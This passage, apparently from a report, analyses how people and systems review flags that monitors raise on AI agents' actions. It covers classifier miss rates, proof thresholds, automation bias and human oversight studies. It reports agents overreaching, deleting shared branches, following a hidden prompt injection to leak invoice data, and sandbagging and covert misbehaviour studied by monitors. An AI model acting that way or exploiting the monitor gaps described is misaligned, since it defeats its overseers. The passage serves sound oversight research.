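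The last column follows from the two formulas. For example, the filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the whole system caught 83%, so about 89% of the correct flags remained after the second pass.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation. In a million actions, the filter would flag 934 of the 1,000 violations and about 84,900 innocent actions, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. After the second pass, 830 correct flags and about 4,000 false ones would remain, so 17% would be correct. The second pass would reverse about 780 false flags for every correct one, compared with about 91 if flags were reversed at random.

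Whether 780 to 1 is a good trade depends on how much harm a false block does. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours, and many dangerous actions would do more harm than that delay. But frequent blocks also interrupt people. With the filter alone, an agent that made 200 calls would run into about 17 false blocks, close to the 20 at which auto mode stops and brings in the user, while the second pass would reduce that to about one.

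The 17% miss rate is the least certain number here because it rests on only 52 cases, of which the system missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The second pass may have reversed between 5% and 25% of correct flags, so it could have removed anywhere from about 350 to 1,700 false flags for each violation it wrongly cleared.

The 52 cases are not a random sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out violations that nobody noticed. There are far more invented thefts, 1,000 in all, but they probably include fewer cases in which it is hard to tell what the user had agreed to, and the classifier makes most of its mistakes on such cases.

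Anthropic tried to reduce those mistakes by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run agents with no checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approve each action themselves.

### What a thinner record does to both errors

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes the accuracy of the evidence from the burden of proof. Accuracy roughly determines how many errors a court makes overall, and the burden of proof determines how those errors divide between punishing the innocent and clearing the guilty. A gap in an agent's record reduces accuracy, and moving the reversal threshold can then reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

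Signal detection theory shows how large the effect is. Suppose a reviewer could sum up the evidence on a flagged action as a single suspicion score. Violations tend to score higher than innocent actions, but the two groups overlap. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their averages can be measured in standard deviations. This distance shrinks as the record becomes less complete.

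The reviewer picks a cutoff and reverses every flag that scores below it. If the company tolerates wrongly reversing 5% of correct flags, the cutoff must be 1.645 standard deviations below the average score for violations. When the average scores for violations and innocent actions are two standard deviations apart, this cutoff is 0.355 standard deviations above the innocent average, and the reviewer reverses about 64% of false flags. When the averages are one standard deviation apart, the cutoff is 0.645 standard deviations below the innocent average, and the reviewer reverses about 26% of false flags.

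| Distance between the two groups | Correct flags reversed | False flags cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 5% | 91% |
| 2 standard deviations | 5% | 64% |
| 1 standard deviation | 5% | 26% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

A company that loses part of its logs may not notice the effect if it looks only at the rate of wrongful reversals, which stays at 5% in every row. With the incomplete record, reviewers leave more false flags in place. If the company required reviewers to keep clearing 64% of false flags after the distance fell from two to one, they would wrongly reverse 26% of correct flags instead of 5%.

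A distance of two represents fairly good evidence. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, about what METR's best monitors achieved in detecting sandbagging when they had access to the agent's reasoning. A distance of one corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

The same method gives a rough estimate of what would happen if Anthropic made auto mode's second pass stricter. The second pass's results on innocent actions and real overeager ones correspond to a distance of about 2.9. If that is right, Anthropic could cut wrongful reversals from 11% to 5% and total misses from 17% to about 11%, but false blocks would rise from 0.4% to about 0.9%. With one violation per 1,000 actions, precision would fall from 17% to 9%.

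A person could also review whatever the second pass leaves blocked. With a distance of two and wrongful reversals at 5%, this third stage would raise precision from 17% to about 35% and total misses from 17% to about 21%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the second pass has already cleared the false flags that were easiest to recognise. Those that remain may look more like violations, which would make the distance between the groups less than two.

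New evidence can reduce both errors, but it can also shift the balance between them. Kaplow gives the example of paying for investigators to help poor defendants. The investigators improve the court's information, but they look for evidence that helps the defence and present only what they choose, so it also becomes harder to convict the guilty. Similarly, if only the agent's user searches for missing logs, the reviewer will mostly receive logs that favour reversal. Kaplow suggests adjusting the threshold to restore the old balance. A reviewer could also ask for the missing logs directly, so that the user doesn't choose which ones the reviewer sees.

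### Standards of proof

Courts express their thresholds in words. In most US civil cases, the side that sues must show that its claim is "more likely than not" to be true. Some matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In a survey that Kaplow cites, federal judges on average put "clear and convincing" at about 75% and reasonable doubt at about 90%, though some people associate reasonable doubt with 95%.

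A company could use these phrases, but it would also have to say what must be proved. "Clear and convincing" could mean that a flag stands only if the evidence clearly shows a violation, which gives a reversal threshold of 75%. It could also mean that a reviewer may reverse a flag only if the evidence clearly shows that the action was acceptable, which gives a threshold of 25%.

This table is for a queue in which one flag in six is correct, as in the branch case before the reviewer found the user's message. The fuller record separates the groups by two standard deviations, and the thinner record separates them by one.

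| Rule | Reverse below | Verdict with nothing to read | Fuller record | Thinner record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold only if a violation is clear | 75% | Reverse | Clears 99% of false flags, reverses 64% of correct ones | Clears over 99%, reverses 99% |
| Go with whichever is more likely | 50% | Reverse | Clears 96%, reverses 42% | Clears 98%, reverses 87% |
| Reverse only if the action was clearly acceptable | 25% | Reverse | Clears 90%, reverses 23% | Clears 84%, reverses 50% |
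| Reverse only if 95% sure it was acceptable | 5% | Uphold | Clears 63%, reverses 5% | Clears 20%, reverses 3% |

Under the "more likely than not" rule, a reviewer who hadn't read the evidence would reverse every flag in this queue, because each starts with only a 17% chance of being correct. To uphold a flag, the reviewer would need evidence that is more than five times as probable after a violation as after innocent work. The 25% rule also leads to reversal by default, even though it seems to protect the monitor's decisions.

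As the record becomes less complete, reviewers' verdicts move closer to what they would have decided with no record at all. Reviewers therefore release more violations in the first three rows and leave most false flags in place in the last row.

Kaplow works through a case with the same starting odds. Of 120 acts before a court, 20 are harmful and 100 are harmless. A piece of evidence appears in 10% of the harmful cases (two) and 5% of the harmless ones (five). The evidence makes guilt more likely, but the chance of guilt is still only 29%, so under the civil standard the court must clear the defendant. In a second example, with 200 harmful acts and 25 harmless ones, a court would find the defendant liable even though the evidence is four times as common in harmless cases.

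A fixed standard therefore gives very different results in different queues. If a developer trained its agents to delete shared branches less often but the monitor's error rates stayed the same, a smaller share of the flags would be correct. Reviewers who followed a "more likely than not" standard would then need stronger evidence than before to uphold a flag.

In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) argues that the civil standard should be a ratio between probabilities instead of an absolute threshold of 0.5. Reviewers could apply a ratio to flags by asking only whether the evidence fits a violation better than it fits innocent work. They would then no longer reverse flags unread, because with no evidence neither account fits better. But they would ignore how often the monitor is right, treating a flag from a queue with 1% precision like one from a queue with 90%.

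The cost-based rule also avoids the problem, but by weighing the harm from each mistake. In the branch case, wrongly upholding a flag does harm *U* and wrongly reversing one does 20*U*, which gives a threshold of 4.8%, almost the same as the one in the table's last row. If 100 of 600 flags are correct, reviewers with the fuller record would cause about 860*U* of harm by following "more likely than not" and about 280*U* by following the 95% rule. Upholding all 600 flags without reading them would cause 500*U*.

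Kaplow would accept this kind of calculation for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Letting an agent run a command is a similar decision. Punishment for past acts is more complicated, because people change their behaviour in response to the burden of proof. A low burden deters harmful acts, but also harmless ones that a court might mistake for them. If reviewers upheld flags on weak evidence and teams lost their agents' permissions as a result, some teams might stop using agents for legitimate clean-up work.

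Kaplow shows that requiring stronger proof can increase the number of innocent people courts punish, because more people then engage in harmless activity and more of them end up in court. Whether the same happens with agents depends on how strongly the people who deploy them react to verdicts.

### Reversal rates in baseball

Sports leagues publish how often reviewers overturn the first decision, which most companies don't. In Major League Baseball, when a team challenges an umpire's call, officials study video of the play and need clear and convincing evidence to overturn the call. According to La Nación's *2025 Major League Baseball Video Review*, which despite its title gives figures for 2026, teams made 1,294 challenges and won 684, or 52.9%.

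A success rate above half doesn't necessarily mean that the officials ignore their own standard. Mitchell Berman, a legal scholar, made a similar point in Slate about American football, where coaches won 40% to 50% of their challenges under a still stricter rule requiring "indisputable visual evidence." He noted that more than 90% of US criminal prosecutions end in conviction, yet few scholars conclude that juries disregard reasonable doubt. Prosecutors mostly bring strong cases, and coaches also have good reason to be selective, because they have few challenges and lose a timeout when one fails.

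Baseball's figures support this explanation. Fox Sports' *The Houston Astros were the most successful team in 2025 video review* (2025) reports that teams won 54.8% of their challenges in 2025, while reviews started by umpires overturned only 25.5% of calls. In 2026, Kansas City won 70% of its challenges and San Francisco won 31% under the same standard, but with about 40 challenges per team, some of that gap is luck.

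Baseball also has a form of review with no deference. Since 2026, players have been able to challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch was in the strike zone. Twelve cameras measure the pitch to within about one-sixth of an inch, according to NBC Sports' *Through MLB’s first weekend, Salvador Perez and the Royals are ABS winners*, and the measurement replaces the umpire's ruling. Of 10,557 challenges, 54% succeeded, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The overall success rate is almost the same as for video review, where officials are supposed to defer to the umpire unless the evidence is clear.

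A company can't tell which standard its reviewers follow from their reversal rate. With the fuller record, reviewers who follow the 95% rule in a queue where one flag in six is correct would reverse about 53% of flags. Reviewers who follow "more likely than not" in a queue where half the flags are correct would reverse 50%. Yet the first group would release 5% of the violations that reached them, and the second 16%.

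Baseball publishes more useful figures because it separates the calls officials confirm from those they let stand for lack of clear evidence. In 2025, officials confirmed 17.3% of challenged calls and let 27.9% stand. The demanding standard for reversal can have changed the result only for the calls they let stand, so if officials had chosen whichever answer was more likely, they would have overturned between 55% and 83% of challenged calls.

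Berman thought criminal courts should copy this distinction, with separate verdicts for people the jury believes innocent and people whose guilt remains unproven. Reviewers could likewise record whether they upheld a flag because the log shows a violation or because the log is missing. Both decisions have the same immediate effect, but only the first is good evidence that the monitor was right.

He also thought football's strict standard was a mistake. Leagues introduced replay to reduce errors, and if a wrong call does equal harm in either direction, choosing the more likely answer produces the fewest errors. That argument is convincing for football, but it depends on equal harm. In the branch case, the two errors do very unequal harm, and a strict standard for reversal does much less damage than a neutral one.

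He also objects that officials seem to follow a standard as demanding as "indisputable" only some of the time, so similar cases can get different verdicts. A company that told its reviewers to reverse a flag only when they were certain might have the same problem.

### When to defer to the monitor

Appeals courts usually leave a trial court's findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong. In a 2009 case cited in Oldfather and Fernholz's *Comparative Procedure on a Sunday Afternoon*, a person claiming disability benefits argued that judges should defer to the plan's administrator only as much as a replay official defers to the referee.

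Deference in this sense means letting a decision stand even though the reviewer would have decided otherwise. Berman gives two reasons for it. The law may have left the decision to the first judge's discretion, or the first judge may have been in a better position to learn the facts.

A company rarely gives its monitor discretion, but it writes the rules the monitor applies. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic's rule on vague clean-up requests is too strict should ask the company to change it, and meanwhile uphold flags that apply it correctly. On questions of fact, the case for deferring to the monitor depends on whether the monitor or the reviewer saw more of what happened.

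Blackman (2009), in *Why aren’t Instant Replays reviewed De Novo?*, quotes the law professor Joseph Blocher, who asked why replay officials don't decide "de novo", or from scratch. He reasoned that a trial judge watches witnesses testify and can learn something from their manner that a transcript leaves out. A referee has no such advantage over an official who can watch the play again in slow motion from several angles.

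Like a replay official, a reviewer of auto mode's flags often has more evidence than the original decision used, because an intact log includes tool outputs that the classifier never received. If the rule depends on who owns the branches, and the list of branches shows that the user created every deleted one, the reviewer has no reason to defer to the classifier's flag.

However, seeing more evidence does not always resolve a case. Sabatino (2024), a New Jersey appeals judge, writes that the usual deference to a lower court's findings may be inappropriate when a recording clearly contradicts them. But he warns that footage can be incomplete or blurry, and that viewers may see what they expect to see. Sabatino (2026) adds that judges often disagree about what a recording shows.

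Magnuson and Thumma argue in *Why Audio-Video Recordings in and of Trial Court Proceedings Should Not Change* that appeals courts should defer to trial courts as much as before, even when the evidence is recorded. They imagine a trial in which all the important evidence is on video, including security footage of a person who has the defendant's height and build but whose face isn't visible. Appeals judges could watch exactly what the jury watched, but they would still have to interpret it. Similarly, a reviewer can read the user's exact request to "clean up old branches," but the request is still ambiguous. The reviewer's reading is better than the monitor's only if the reviewer is better at interpreting such requests.

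Deferring to the monitor makes most sense when it had information that the reviewer can't see, such as a list of branches that has since disappeared. The flag may then be the only remaining evidence of what the list contained. The reviewer should start from the precision of the monitor's past flags in cases where it had such a list. This may be higher than the monitor's overall precision.

The reviewer should also give less weight to any reassuring evidence that the monitor had already read. In the branch case, the user's message about dead branches lowered the odds of a violation from 1:5 to 1:30. That calculation assumed the message was six times as probable after an authorised deletion as after an unauthorised one. Suppose this ratio holds for all deletions, with the message appearing in 60% of authorised cases and 10% of unauthorised ones. It would still hold for the flagged deletions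 if the monitor ignored such messages.

Now suppose the monitor takes these messages into account, and flags only 1% of authorised deletions that come with one but 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 authorised deletions, it would flag 6 of the 600 with the message and 20 of the 400 without it. The message would then appear in only 23% of the false flags, compared with 10% of the correct ones if the monitor catches violations equally well with or without the message. Finding the message would lower the odds of a violation only to about 1 to 11.5, a probability of 8%, so the reviewer should uphold the flag.

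The monitor raised this flag despite the message, so something else in the session probably looked suspicious, perhaps the list that has since disappeared. Auto mode's classifier also reads the user's messages, so a reviewer could give those messages less weight when judging its flags too. The same reasoning would not apply to tool outputs that the classifier never received.

A company can measure the discount by comparing how often such messages appear among past flags that proved correct and among those that proved false. It should allow reversals even when the monitor had access to more of the record than the reviewer, because a monitor can read a complete session and still be wrong about most of the actions it flags. If the odds of a violation remain below the threshold after the discount, the reviewer should reverse the flag.

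## How accurately people review AI actions and automated warnings

The calculations so far used assumed error rates for reviewers, such as wrongly reversing one correct flag in ten. Real people can do much worse. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers approved or refused an AI agent's actions when prompted in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

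They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
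| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had been able to veto the classifier's flags and had made the same choices, only the 137 commands (13%) that both the testers and the classifier rejected would have been stopped, and the testers would have reversed 85% of the correct flags. If either could have stopped a command alone, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped without the testers. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where it most needed help.

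Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who approve things quickly.

The 13% doesn't predict how people would review flags, because the testers saw an ordinary permission prompt with no warning. A warning would presumably have made many of them look harder. They also had less reason to protect a codebase that wasn't theirs, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that even on Anthropic's figures, auto mode would let through 11% of the dangerous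 commands.

The study also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier or tester that rejected every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier false-block rate of 0.4% suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, but that figure comes from different data.

In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. (Anthropic earlier put the rate at 7%.) Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. So people do reject what the agent proposes in some situations, but the difference between these rates doesn't measure accuracy. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and most permission prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval.

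A refusal is stronger evidence about whether a command is dangerous than an approval is. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command. They then approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of ordinary ones, so an approval lowers the odds of danger by only about 11%. These ratios are rough because the rates come from different groups, testers and real users, but they suggest that a company shouldn't treat a click on "approve" as proof that somebody checked the command.

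Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

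### Deference to automation

A reviewer who sees a monitor's verdict may also trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person acts on a mistaken alert. Upholding a false flag because the monitor's verdict sounded confident is a commission error.

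Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured both for Microsoft, with 167 professional security analysts. They judged real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, which is a fraudulent attempt to get passwords or money. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email, with a short reason. A control group worked without the AI. (A third group had the emails in the AI's order but didn't know it.)

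The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono inserted some. Each analyst who saw the AI's verdicts received 25 emails, including one harmless email with a false flag and one malicious email that the AI appeared to have cleared. For both, Bono also replaced the AI's explanation with one that supported the false verdict. The analysts knew that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

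| AI's verdict on the email | What the analyst did | AI's verdict shown | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| False flag | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Threat wrongly cleared | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Correctly cleared | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |

Analysts missed 17% of these threats when they worked alone and 46% when the AI had called the email harmless. The effect on false flags was only six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A person who reviews only flagged actions would therefore be at less risk of deferring to the monitor than one who also reviews actions it has cleared.

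Bono concludes that the analysts weren't rubber-stamping the AI's flags, and the figures support this, but the analysts weren't very good at choosing which flags to reverse. If 80 of 100 flags were correct, analysts with these rates would reverse about 10 correct flags and 9 false ones. The trial awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless email, so the analysts would score about 291 points, while someone who upheld all 100 flags without reading them would score 320.

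The estimate for false flags is the weakest part of this calculation. Bono made the false flags from five emails, and each analyst saw only one. Bono had also checked that the planted reasons didn't obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real monitor's mistaken reason might. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common assumption that a human check can only improve a system. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful decisions.

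### Loss of trust after false alarms

The AI in Microsoft's trial was right about most of its flags. When most flags are false, people may stop responding to them.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so when a quarter were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

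Matching is a poor strategy for a reviewer who can't tell correct flags from false ones. In the earlier queue, where 24% of flags are correct, a reviewer who upheld a random 24% of them would reverse 76% of the correct flags. If upholding a false flag does *U* of harm and a wrongful reversal does 20 times as much, this would cause about 383*U* of harm per 100 flags, compared with 76*U* for upholding them all.

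A reviewer is right to treat a flag from an unreliable monitor as weaker evidence. But it is a mistake to skip some flags for that reason instead of weighing the other evidence and the harm each kind of error would cause. Reviewers have an advantage over the students because they can usually check the log, though after reading 30 false flags in a row they may not bother to open the next one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion," in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes went back to human judgement, despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Giving people some control over the algorithm made them more willing to use it.

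### Missed targets when targets are rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no monitor is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when they rarely found anything.

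Some of these misses seem to be hasty slips. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people change their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues later found that rarity mainly made people readier to answer "no" (a shift in cutoff, in signal detection theory), so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms.

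Reviewing an agent's log involves similar conditions to searching a picture, but the tasks are very different, so the percentages shouldn't be expected to match. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of the flags were correct, so a reviewer would typically read about 60 flags for each real violation. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study also fits the rarity effect, since testers late in a session had approved dozens of harmless commands in a row. But boredom and fatigue fit the drop equally well, and the study can't separate these explanations.

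False alarms and rarity are separate mechanisms, but they occur together in a queue of flags, because low precision means that most flags are false and real violations are rare among the flags. A company that improves its monitor's precision gives its reviewers fewer false flags to read, and may also make them better at recognising the correct ones.

### Overrides in child welfare and bail

Laboratory tasks usually leave out the knowledge that people bring to their own jobs. Two studies of real decisions found opposite results when people with such knowledge overruled an algorithm.

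In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes displayed the wrong score.

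The error let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether workers noticed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with more robust methods, found that workers tended slightly to defer when overriding required approval, but overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. When the tool underestimated the risk, workers avoided the omission errors that deferring to it would have caused.

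These results call for caution because most of the mistaken scores were close to the correct ones. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so an override that agrees with it may not have been the best decision for the child.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

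Private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks, could explain the difference. The hotline workers heard the call and could look up the family's history. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they could see the correct information behind the miscalculated inputs. A worker who saw several past investigations on the screen would have good reason to distrust a score calculated as if there were none. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful minority of judges used relevant private information more and overreacted less to vivid events.

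Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which retail managers often reduced performance when they overrode automated pricing and stock systems. But some store managers improved on the algorithm's stock orders by considering factors the algorithm left out, such as in-store handling costs.

Private information can't be the whole explanation, because judges also know things that the algorithm doesn't, and most of them still did worse. The hotline workers' extra information probably helped because it bore directly on the tool's mistake. The tool had the wrong facts, and the right ones were in the records. A bail algorithm can have every fact right and still wrongly predict what a defendant will do, and no document in the file would reveal that mistake.

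The two studies also measured different things. The hotline study measured whether people resisted scores that the county knew were wrong, while the bail study compared people's overrides with an algorithm that was working normally. The hotline workers might make poor overrides when the scores are correct, and the judges might be good at noticing a broken algorithm.

People may also follow mistaken advice more readily in one direction than the other. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on transcripts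 of caseworkers' discussions, that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If reviewers treat a monitor's scores this way, the scores will influence them least in uncertain cases, where they could do the most to settle the verdict.

The hotline study is the better model for flags on agents when the reviewer has specific information that the monitor lacked, such as the list of deleted branches. The bail study is a closer match when both had the same ambiguous request and the reviewer only has a different feeling about it.

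### Judging agents with less evidence

There is still little research on how people oversee AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on human oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. However, several experiments from 2026 use tasks that closely resemble a reviewer's job.

In the most relevant study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, and varied how much evidence the volunteers had. In one scenario, a user wants to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so only the earlier steps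 show that the request breaks the user's rule.

Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on violations.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
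| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More evidence helped people considerably, though those with the complete log still approved nearly a third of the violations. In the earlier model, the added evidence increased the separation between violations and legitimate requests from about 1.3 to about 1.6 standard deviations. The last screen may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

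Volunteers approved 73% of all requests when they saw the short description and 60% when they saw the full log. If a mistaken approval does more harm than a mistaken refusal, approval should have been lower with the short description, because someone who can't check whether an action is safe should be more reluctant to allow it. But the volunteers with the short description couldn't see the user's restriction and may not have realised that anything was missing. A reviewer who knows that part of a log is missing might be more careful.

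No monitor had flagged these requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with something closer to a flag. People from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far.

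People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238). Those who saw only the model's referrals approved 46% (142 of 308). Seven of every ten referrals were correct, and people reversed nearly half of those. Seeing only the suspicious actions didn't make people stricter, perhaps because the prompts described each action without recommending a verdict.

Some of these approvals were arguably not mistakes. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Participants were also playing the user, who can give permission on the spot, whereas a reviewer reading a log afterwards can only judge what someone else had authorised.

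People can also check carefully without testing for the actual fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible tests. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. They checked beyond the required test in 65 cases, but they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault in only 35, and misread it in 5 of those. Of the confidence ratings they gave in cases they failed to fix, 79% were 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence or list of checks may therefore be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

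Their alertness also faded quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 faulty solutions that came immediately after one that had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks, but it resembles what happened to Anthropic's testers after long runs of harmless prompts.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help people review an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions,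 although the tasks differed. In the third, accuracy was 77% with a new interface built around the checklist and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

The second study also let people answer "insufficient information to confirm," which resembles holding a case open. During the study, the researchers realised that this was a reasonable answer for several tasks, and they decided afterwards which ones. The third study allowed only yes or no. Neither study shows how well people judge when a gap in the evidence is serious enough to justify waiting.

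Hossain and colleagues tested a third verdict, "unknown," but only in their automated monitor. When part of the agent's activity was hidden from the monitor, blocking whenever the monitor returned "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%, from 83% with a full view.

No published experiment seems to have reproduced all the conditions of real flag review, in which reviewers see a flag, know that part of the record is missing, and can uphold the flag, reverse it or hold the case open. Microsoft's analysts had all the evidence for the flags they saw, and Hossain's volunteers, who lacked evidence, were not shown flags. A company that needs to know how its own reviewers handle flags on incomplete records will have to test them, for example with cases whose answers it already knows.

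## Designing the review procedure

A company has to decide in advance who reviews a flag, what that person sees, which verdicts they may give, and what happens if they give none. The branch case shows why each choice matters. The company lets agents delete only branches that belong to the user who asked. The agent has already deleted twelve branches from the shared server, and the log is missing the list of remote branches. One in six flags in this queue is correct, and wrongly reversing a flag does 20 times as much harm as wrongly upholding one.

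### Routing the flag

Most companies can't have a person review every flag, so they need a rule for choosing. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, describe one that they used to label more than 2,500 long agent runs for a safety benchmark. Software first checks what it can establish mechanically, such as whether the agent really shared a file and whether the policy allowed it. Language models then answer narrow questions about whatever remains, and the system rejects any answer that cites no evidence. A run goes to a person if any of these conditions holds:

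- The models reach materially different conclusions.
- A model's confidence falls below a set level.
- The mechanical checks show what changed, but not whether the agent was justified.
- Something went wrong during the run, and its effect on the outcome is unclear.
- The evidence supports more than one plausible reading.

The branch case would qualify, because software can confirm that the branches are gone but can't tell whether "clean up old branches" covered them.

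These rules suit a benchmark, where people only need to settle doubtful labels. On live flags, they would miss the models' confident mistakes. Two models could both read the user's request as permission for the deletion, and no person would review the flag. The rules also don't account for harm. A model may be 97% sure that a deletion was acceptable, but the remaining 3% chance of a violation is close to the 4.8% threshold in the branch case. A company should therefore also send human reviewers any flag on an irreversible action that affects others, even when the models agree.

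Having people review selected cases can work better than having them review every case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues on covert misbehaviour by agents. Sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment used one artificial setting, so the gain could be quite different in a company's own queue.

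Each flag also needs a named owner. Jarmak argues that the owner must have the power to reject the work, ask for evidence or let the agent resume, and suggests testing this by sending a real rejection through the system. If the person who receives the branch flag can't suspend the agent's permission to delete, their verdict may have no effect.
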